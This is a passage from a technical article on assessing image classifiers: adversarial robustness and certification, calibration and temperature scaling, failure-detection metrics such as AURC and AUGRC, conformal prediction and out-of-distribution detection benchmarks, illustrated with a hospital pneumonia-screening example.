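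max L(x + δ, y), over all perturbations δ within the limit.

Adversarial training with ten attack steps per batch requires about eleven gradient computations per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) notes that this extra computation makes adversarial training hard to apply to large networks and datasets.

The leaders on RobustBench are not new. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found in July 2026 that the newest models on it dated from 2024.

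| Benchmark and limit | Leading network | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The first network learned from 300 million synthetic images. *MIMIR* (2023) describes how the ImageNet leader began by learning to reconstruct partly hidden images from perturbed versions. It leads the second network by only 0.12 points, or about six of the 5,000 images in RobustBench's example ImageNet test.

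Even the top-ranked ImageNet model misclassifies 40% of images under attack, at half the L∞ limit used for CIFAR-10. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that they scored an average of 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than standard networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, under the L∞ limit, the gap was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons used a related architecture. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training also affects other qualities, including the balance between classes. An organisation that faces no attackers may therefore be giving up accuracy for protection it does not need.

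### Certification by randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer, whatever attack somebody invents later. For large networks, the best-known method is *randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It makes many copies of the image, adds random bell-curve (Gaussian) noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If p₁ is the probability of the most common class, p₂ that of the runner-up and σ the standard deviation of the noise, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the answer, where

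R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "horse" and 10% as "car". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. At worst, the share of "horse" answers falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). The share is therefore at least 75% when d is 0.3. It can't fall to 50%, where "car" could be as common an answer as "horse", until d reaches 0.64.

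In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "horse", the true probability of that label is above about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to about 0.56. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and only to the image it was computed for. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a classifier can be stable and wrong. It also doesn't cover changes whose L2 norm exceeds the certified radius, which rotating the image or changing the lighting can easily produce.

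A radius of 0.64 is also small. Spread evenly over the 150,000 colour values of an ImageNet picture, it allows each value to change by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows every value to change by four steps (4/255), which gives an L2 size of about 6.1, so this certificate would not cover that test.

Other methods prove robustness for the network itself by calculating how much its outputs can change. RobustBench includes one such network for CIFAR-10. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24% at the 8/255 limit, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But its ordinary accuracy is 44.73%, less than half the leader's.

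### Differences between classes

A network can be robust on average and still be easy to attack on one class. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined this for 22 networks from RobustBench without running any attacks. They give each image a score, which they treat as a certified lower limit on the L2 size of any perturbation that changes the network's answer, and average the scores within each class. The score is 1.25 times the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable other class, or zero if the network misclassifies the image. The horse photograph would score 1.25 × (0.844 − 0.114), or 0.91.

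"Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher average scores also tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. But a larger gap need not mean that the weakest class is worse off:

| CIFAR-10 network | Average score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap | AutoAttack robust accuracy (L2 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 73.7% |
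| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.652 | 0.435 | 72.9% |

Augustin2020 had a larger gap between its strongest and weakest classes than Wu2020, but its weakest class scored higher than Wu2020's strongest. Inequality between classes was lower in Augustin2020 relative to the average, and on ImageNet this relative inequality fell steadily as robust accuracy rose.

The last column also gives reason to doubt that the scores guarantee robustness. The two networks are almost equally robust under attack, but their average scores differ nearly fivefold. The scores depend on confidence, which a developer can raise by scaling up the logits without changing any answer. If the scores are calculated from softmax probabilities, doing this to the standard CIFAR-10 network would push the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25, even though attacks with an L2 size of at most 0.5 fool that network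 every time.

Of the five ImageNet networks, the two with the lowest average robustness each had a class with no certified robustness, a score of 0.000. Under the scoring rule, a class scores 0.000 only if the network gets practically every image in that class wrong or barely right, so such a class has a problem even without an attacker.

An assessor can check each class more directly by running AutoAttack and reporting the robust accuracy for each one. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each of these accuracies is uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way. A claim about one class therefore requires more images of it.

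## Testing whether confidence can be relied on

The hospital's sample claim relies on the pneumonia classifier's probabilities in two ways. First, the classifier flags an X-ray when it puts the probability of pneumonia above 5%. This rule needs good *calibration*, meaning that confidence agrees with the share of predictions that are correct. About 5% of the X-rays given a 5% probability should therefore show pneumonia. Second, the classifier abstains on up to 10% of X-rays and passes them to a radiologist, which helps only if those are the X-rays it is most likely to get wrong. This requires good *failure detection*, meaning that errors get lower confidence than correct answers.

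A classifier can have either without the other. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 images:

| Classifier | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | AUROC for separating right from wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify which 20 answers are wrong. Rejecting answers with confidence below 0.97 would remove all of Classifier B's errors, even though it is badly overconfident.

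Vashistha and Farahi (2024) argue in *U-Trustworthy Models* that good decisions depend on how a classifier ranks cases. They show that a miscalibrated classifier can support decisions well if it ranks cases properly, and they recommend AUROC as the measure of trustworthiness. Good ranking is enough if the hospital can choose its threshold by trying several on labelled X-rays. But the hospital set its 5% threshold in advance, based on how serious each kind of error is, so it also needs the classifier to be calibrated.

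### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(the prediction is correct | the confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so testers group similar confidences into bins. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. For a perfectly calibrated classifier the points lie on the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they lie below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here is an example with 100 predictions:

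| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.08.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose the lowest bin contains ten predictions at 0.45, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.55, of which three are right. Both halves are off by 0.25, but in opposite directions, so the gaps cancel. Splitting the bin at 0.5 raises the ECE from 0.08 to 0.13. Very narrow bins instead overstate the calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives confidences close to 0.8 and every prediction has its own bin, each correct answer counts as a gap of about 0.2 and each wrong one as a gap of about 0.8, so the ECE is about 0.32 instead of 0.

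Even with sensible bins, chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 50 predictions made with 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy will typically differ from 90% by 3 or 4 percentage points. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats calibration error as a test statistic. The test's p-value is the probability that a calibrated classifier would produce an error at least as large as the measured one.

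ECE also checks only the confidence in the chosen class, which can mislead the hospital. Suppose a classifier gives half the X-rays a 4% probability of pneumonia when the true rate among them is 8%, and the other half a 96% probability when the true rate is 100%. Its confidence is always 96% and it is right 96% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But the hospital would not flag the first half, even though their 8% risk is above the 5% threshold. The hospital should therefore draw the reliability diagram for the probability of pneumonia itself, with narrow bins around 5%.

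The *Brier score* doesn't use bins. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the class probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The horse photograph, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, scores 0.04 if the label is "horse" and 1.50 if it is "car". Lower scores are better, and a classifier gets the best average score when its probabilities are the true ones. Unlike NetTrustScore, the average therefore can't be improved by exaggerating confidence. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a very accurate classifier can score well despite being overconfident. Reporting the ECE alongside it makes this easier to spot.

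### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. A likely reason is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the test images rose, because the network's probability estimates got worse even as its classifications improved.

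*Temperature scaling*, arguably the most common correction according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax:

probabilities = softmax(logits / T)

Developers leave the network unchanged and choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a separate set of labelled images. A T above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, the horse photograph's logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "horse" falls from 0.84 to 0.63.

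Dividing the logits by a temperature T never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, it also doesn't change the order of the confidences, so it can't improve failure detection. A single value of T can't correct a network that is overconfident about some images and underconfident about others.

### Calibration after a distribution shift

Temperature scaling assumes that the images used to choose T come from the same source as those the model later classifies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration when this assumption fails. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with images including chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal scans and wildlife photographs, and tested them on images from other scanners, places or populations.

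For single models, adding about one picture of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images improved calibration on shifted images in every task, although the textures had nothing to do with the tasks. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifts, but it often worsened calibration on ordinary images. The textures probably push the correction towards lower confidence, which suits shifted images because accuracy is lower there.

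Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. Averaging the outputs of three models (an ensemble) helped further, especially when temperature scaling was applied to each model before averaging. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, so developers can't assume that measures that work separately will also work together.

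Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a correction that varies from image to image. TrustMix measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The greater the distance, the less weight it gives to the classifier's logits and the more to a fallback, which by default reflects the network's average output on the training data. It learns how quickly to reduce the weight from ordinary validation images, some of which are more unusual than others. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, with the strongest level of corruption, the ECE was as follows:

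| Correction | Clean images | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but made it much worse on corrupted ones. The uncorrected network was probably underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence, which was then too high for the corrupted images it classified less accurately. TrustMix avoided this, but on corrupted images its improvement over no correction was within the margin of error. Its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was still 0.19, compared with 0.23 for temperature scaling, so a confidence of 90% could mean an accuracy closer to 70%. Ziomek and colleagues tested image classifiers only on artificial corruptions, so TrustMix still needs testing on images from new scanners and hospitals.

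A hospital should measure calibration on its own images, before and after any correction. If it expects images taken under several conditions, such as with fixed and portable scanners, it should measure calibration separately for each.

### Local calibration

*Local calibration* requires a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy among similar images, not just among all images given the same confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 X-rays a confidence of 0.8. Half come from fixed scanners, where it is right 90% of the time, and half from portable scanners, where it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks calibrated, but a radiologist who relies on the 0.8 for a portable X-ray will overestimate the chance that the classifier is right.

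Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, define trustworthiness by this property. They draw on a theory that bases trust on competence, and apply it to tasks where people use the probabilities themselves. Their test of local calibration uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two images are. Such a test works roughly as follows in the scanner example:

1. For each X-ray, subtract the confidence from the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average difference is +0.1 for fixed scanners and −0.1 for portable ones.
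2. Multiply the differences for pairs of X-rays. The average product is 0.01 if both come from the same kind of scanner and −0.01 if they don't.
3. Average the products, giving more weight to similar pairs. With equal weights the result would be about zero, but if X-rays from the same kind of scanner count as more similar, it is positive.
4. Calculate how often chance would produce such a large result if the classifier were locally calibrated.

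According to the conference abstract, the method also includes a tool for measuring biases, and existing corrections were insufficient for local calibration. The scanner example shows why, since raising the temperature would improve calibration for portable scanners but worsen it for fixed ones.

Taken to its limit, the definition requires the classifier to output the true probability for every image, which no finite test can check. In practice, the result depends on how the kernel measures similarity. If it compares features that don't reflect the type of scanner, the test will miss the problem. A small test set may also fail to reveal poor calibration, so passing the test doesn't prove that the classifier is well calibrated. A reliability diagram for each group the hospital has already listed as important is easier to interpret than the kernel test, which is more useful for finding problems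 in groups that nobody thought to list.

### Ranking errors below correct answers

To test failure detection, assessors sort predictions by confidence and accept them from the top down. *Coverage* is the share of predictions accepted, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. Here are the five predictions from the AUROC example, with errors in third and fifth place:

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
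| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a *risk-coverage curve*. The area under the selective-risk curve (AURC) is roughly the average of the fourth column, here 0.20, and lower is better. Generalised risk divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones.

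Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, proposed AURC as a common measure for four research fields that worked on the same problem but used separate tests. One field used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates errors from correct answers. But many methods change the classifier and therefore its errors, and a method can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. If the classifier above made two more errors, each with a confidence of 0.1, its AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92 while its accuracy fell from 60% to 43%. Research on unknown-class images had a different problem, because it tested whether a score identifies unusual images rather than the classifier's errors.

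Jaeger and colleagues therefore set three requirements: a single score that takes the classifier's accuracy into account, tests on many kinds of shift, and evaluation against the classifier's actual errors. They then compared methods from all four fields on tissue slides, wildlife photographs, corrupted images and other data. Plain softmax confidence, which most of the other methods were meant to improve on, performed best overall.

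Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, concluded that AURC was itself flawed. Their paper, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), showed that it gives far too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence. When 1,000 predictions are ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place, because selective risk divides by the number of predictions accepted so far, which is small at the top of the list.

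On CIFAR-10, AURC preferred one method to another that was more accurate and ranked errors better. The better method lost because of a handful of its 446 errors, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore amplify the effect of label errors. Traub and colleagues replaced it with AUGRC, the area under the generalised-risk curve, where the error in first place counts only about twice as much as the one in 500th. For right-or-wrong scoring it equals

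AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy and AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. For the five predictions, this is ⅙ × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4², or 0.12. AUGRC is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong and is still accepted, if the threshold is the confidence of another randomly chosen prediction. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always improves it. The change matters in practice, because the three best of 13 methods were different under AUGRC on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues examined.

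AUGRC is suitable for comparing methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that a hospital would never use. To test its own claim, under which the classifier may abstain on at most 10% of X-rays, the hospital should look at the errors that remain at 90% coverage.

### A test of combining signals

Confidence can be combined with other signals to predict errors. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this with a ResNet-18 that classified 92.92% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Gogulapati used logistic regression, a simple model, to predict the probability of an error from three signals: the softmax confidence; the *entropy*, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes; and the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class.

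Confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.923, so the AUGRC is 0.077 × 0.9292 × 0.0708 + ½ × 0.0708², or about 0.0076. At this accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 0.0025 and a random one 0.035. The other AUGRC values in the table follow from the same formula.

| Score | AUROC | AUGRC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
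| Confidence | 0.923 | 0.0076 | 8 | 283 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0075 | 8 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0142 | 48 | 461 |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0103 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, mainly among the images the classifier was most sure about. Gogulapati suggests that the confidences for these images are so close together that noise in the distances reorders them, but didn't test this explanation. The difference almost disappears at 90% coverage, so it would matter little to a hospital that abstains on 10% of images, but a lot to one that automates only the easiest half.

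The three-signal model's probabilities were slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019 compared with 0.026 for confidence and entropy. That gap is too small to mean much, but it confirms that calibration and ranking need separate tests. The study used one trained network and one simple distance measure, and it didn't test ShiftGuard on shifted images. A better distance measure might still help, particularly after a shift.

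### Scores for single predictions

Other methods assess whether a user should trust a particular prediction. The *Trust Score*, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes untypical training examples, then divides the image's distance to the training images of the nearest other class by its distance to those of the predicted class. If an image is at distance 2 from the horses and 6 from the cars, the nearest other class, its Trust Score for "horse" is 3. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. The method requires a lot of computation with large datasets, as Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*.

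Luo and colleagues studied *learned predictors*, which are second networks trained to predict whether the classifier is right. Because a good classifier is usually right, such a predictor can do well in training by approving almost everything. On ImageNet, one existing method approved all of the classifier's wrong answers, which were about 16% of its predictions. If it also approved all the correct answers, it would be right 84% of the time but useless. Luo and colleagues improved the predictors with a loss that separates right from wrong answers more strongly. An assessor should always ask what share of errors a learned predictor catches, rather than accept its overall accuracy.

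In *TRUST*, Harikumar and Rana (2025) make small changes to an image until the classifier is almost certain of its original answer, then compare the image's features before and after. If the features are similar, the image was already a typical example of its predicted class and gets a high score. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 92.1% of all images and on 99.7% of the 60% with the highest scores. The AURC was 0.011.

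Harikumar and Rana give no result for plain softmax confidence on the network they used to test TRUST. Gogulapati's network, which was only slightly more accurate, had an AURC of 0.0086 with confidence alone. The two networks differ, so this doesn't prove that TRUST is worse. But without a direct comparison, a user has little reason to adopt TRUST, which also takes several seconds per image.

These scores apply to single images, but assessors can test them only on groups of images. They can find out how often predictions with a score of 3 are right, but not whether the score was appropriate for a particular patient.

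### Thresholds and prediction sets with guarantees

A ranking doesn't determine where to set the threshold. Gogulapati set it using 1,000 labelled calibration images. At one entropy threshold, the classifier accepted 846 of them and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper limit on the true error rate was 4.0%, allowing for chance and for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size in the study, which met the target of 5%. On the test images, the classifier accepted 85% of predictions at this threshold, with an error rate of 2.1%. With only 250 calibration images, it accepted 71% at the best entropy threshold that met the target, and no threshold on the distance-based scores met the target. A hospital with few labelled X-rays may therefore need its classifier to abstain more often, even if the classifier is good.

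*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee without abstaining. It returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, with 99 calibration images, it works like this:

1. For each calibration image, subtract the probability of the correct class from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.90.
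3. For a new image, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.90, or 0.10.

The horse photograph would get the set "horse or car", because "horse" has a probability of 0.84 and "car" 0.11, while "boat" has only 0.04. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although a bad classifier will produce large sets of little use.

The 90% is an average over all images, so if one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, always answering "no pneumonia" would achieve it. The hospital can avoid this by doing the first two steps separately for X-rays with and without pneumonia. If a set contains both answers, the X-ray goes to a radiologist.

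The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Ziomek and colleagues point out that this may not hold after a distribution shift. If the correct class has a probability of at least 0.10 for only 75% of images from a new camera, only 75% of the sets will contain it, and the method's output will not reveal the problem. Gogulapati's thresholds depend on a similar assumption. To detect such a failure, the hospital has to have radiologists regularly label a random sample of new X-rays and count how many of the sets contain the correct class.

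## Testing whether unknown classes are recognised

If a technician sends an X-ray of a hand to the pneumonia classifier by mistake, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are both wrong, and so is a prediction set that contains both. The sample claim therefore requires the classifier to abstain on at least 95% of images outside its domain. Researchers call the task of flagging such images out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

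### How the test works

Assessors collect known-class images, which the classifier should accept, and unknown-class images, which it should flag. A *detector* gives every image a score that should be higher for known classes. The assessors set a threshold using only the known-class images, because nobody can be sure what the unknown ones will look like in use. By convention, they choose it so that 95% of the known-class images score above it. FPR@95 is the share of unknown-class images that also score above it. For example, with 200 known-class chest X-rays and 40 unknown-class hand X-rays, 190 of the chest X-rays score above the threshold. If 10 hand X-rays also do, FPR@95 is 25%, which exceeds the 5% limit in the sample claim.

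Most studies also report AUROC, with known-class images as the positive cases. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unknown images at the threshold a hospital uses. The threshold also flags 5% of ordinary chest X-rays, which is half of the 10% on which the classifier may abstain under the sample claim.

### Scores computed from the classifier

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute a score from its outputs or features. The baseline is plain confidence, also called the *maximum softmax probability*. The *energy score* uses the logits z₁ to z_K instead:

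energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The horse photograph from the start, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, has a confidence of 0.84 and an energy score of 3.17. An image with logits of 0, −2 and −3 has the same confidence, because only the differences between logits affect the softmax. But its energy score is 0.17, which suggests that there was little evidence for any class.

Other detectors check whether an image's features resemble those of the training images. The *Mahalanobis* score is

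score = −min (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), over all classes c

where h is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much features vary within classes. Suppose one feature typically varies by 0.5 and another by 0.1, independently. An image that is 0.5 away from the horse average on the first feature has a squared distance of 1, but one that is 0.5 away on the second has a squared distance of 25. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature list to the same length. The *nearest-neighbour* score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and uses the distance to the k-th closest training image.

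Hybrid detectors combine both kinds of information. ViM, for example, measures how much of an image's feature list lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary, and turns this into an extra logit, z₀, for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then

exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If z₀ were 2 for the horse photograph, this would be 7.39 / (7.39 + 23.80), or 0.24.

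### Scores that use class names

A vision-language model can compare an image with any list of names, including names of classes it should reject. Each name gets a weight of exp(similarity / 0.01), where the similarity between image and name is at most 1. A method called MCM uses only the known names and takes the largest softmax probability. NegLabel adds *negative labels*, which are names of other things:

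score = total weight of known names / total weight of known and negative names

Suppose a photograph of a donkey has a similarity of 0.30 to "horse" and 0.20 to both "car" and "boat". MCM gives it a score of almost 1. If the negative labels include "donkey", with a similarity of 0.32, NegLabel gives it a score of 0.12.

Negative labels also help when images of the known classes look unusual. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MCM got much worse when the known-class images came from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNetV2, and that NegLabel did much better.

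### How the choice of unknown images decides the result

Researchers call unknown classes *near* if they resemble the known ones and *far* if they don't. Near classes are generally harder to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on the EVA02-L version of EVA-02 and reported the best result for each set of unknown images. The last column below gives results from *In or Out?*, in which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each older set for objects that do belong to an ImageNet class.

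| Set of unknown images | FPR@95 of the best detector | Images that show a known class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Removed by hand |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | Removed by hand |
| Places | 25.3% | 59.5% |
| Species | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Removed by hand |

The same network fails to flag between 1% and 65% of unknown images. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user can't pick the best detector after seeing the results.

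Places and Species contain so many known objects because their makers compared class names rather than pictures. Places has a class "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images contain a known object by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. A perfect detector would accept all of these images, so its FPR@95 on Places would be about 60%. EVA-02's 25.3% is lower only because the detector flagged many pictures that it should have accepted.

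Contamination can also penalise the better of two networks. One picture of a flying fox has oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the benchmark counted the image as correctly flagged. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the measured FPR@95 fell, in some cases by more than half.

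They then built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Results varied widely between classes. The best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal images and 84% of doughnut images as known classes. Networks often took the fur seals for sea lions and the doughnuts for bagels. An average over classes hides such failures, so an assessment should report results for each class.

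Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, and tested detectors on each set. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis and ViM scores each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one convolutional network, they accepted every black, white and grey image. A faulty scanner could produce a black image, so a hospital should include black images in its test.

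### Detecting a new style instead of a new class

Images of unknown classes usually come from a different source than images of known ones, and a detector may respond to that difference instead of to the unfamiliar class. To rule this out, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* from 31,807 images in 637 classes of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection to which ImageNet-1k belongs. They excluded classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k or look too much like one of its classes. The table gives the average AUROC for 13 convolutional networks.

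| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ViM and energy beat plain confidence on OpenImage-O, whose images come from another source, but not on ImageNet-OOD. None of the other detectors in the study beat confidence there by a full point. Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so the detectors were more likely to flag a sketch of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one. Small changes to a photograph can also make a known class look unknown to a detector. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but its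 ViM score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the unknown images, was now higher than those of only 62%.

When a hospital buys a new scanner, the detector for a chest X-ray classifier might flag every chest X-ray from it while accepting hand X-rays from the old one. Assessors should therefore include shifted images of known classes and report how many the detector flags.

ImageNet-OOD also has a weakness. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that many modern networks were trained on ImageNet-21k and may have seen similar images. EVA-02 is one of these networks, so its 18.8% may be too favourable.

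The opposite mistake is to treat a class from the training set as unknown. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, and got an AUROC of 0.326. Both the network and the detector had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An AUROC far below 0.5 suggests this mistake if the known images have not changed in style.

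### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for unknown classes inside ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation images to which the relabelling project ReImageNet had assigned no class. For each image, annotators saw a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and the ImageNet classes most likely to be confused with it. Two annotators judged each image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed.

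The annotators confirmed 655 images as unknown, found that 962 did show an ImageNet class, and judged 980 too ambiguous to decide. They gave each unknown image a specific label, using 522 different labels. For example, an image originally labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had explicitly marked as showing no ImageNet class, only 205 were clear cases, so a single round of relabelling is not enough to build such a test.

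None of the eight networks trained on ImageNet labels did well. Their best FPR@95 ranged from 80.2% for ResNet-50 to 64.4% for DINOv3, with EVA-02 at 65.0%. With 655 images, chance accounts for less than 4 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap to NINCO's 16.9%.

For vision-language models, the result depended mostly on the negative labels:

| Negative labels | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g | Average of eight models |
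| --- | --- | --- |
| None (best of seven scores) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet, a lexical database | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 500 categories suggested by a language model (the EOE method) | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Those relatives and the WordNet words | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The true labels of the unknown images | 6.0% | 13.8% |

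The WordNet words are deliberately unlike the known classes, so few of them describe a fish that people mistake for a ray. Asking a language model for close relatives of the known classes works better, but the best usable setup still accepts about half of the unknown images as known. The last row shows that SigLIP2-g can tell most of these images from the known classes when it is given their true labels, but this is not a usable detector because nobody has those labels in advance.

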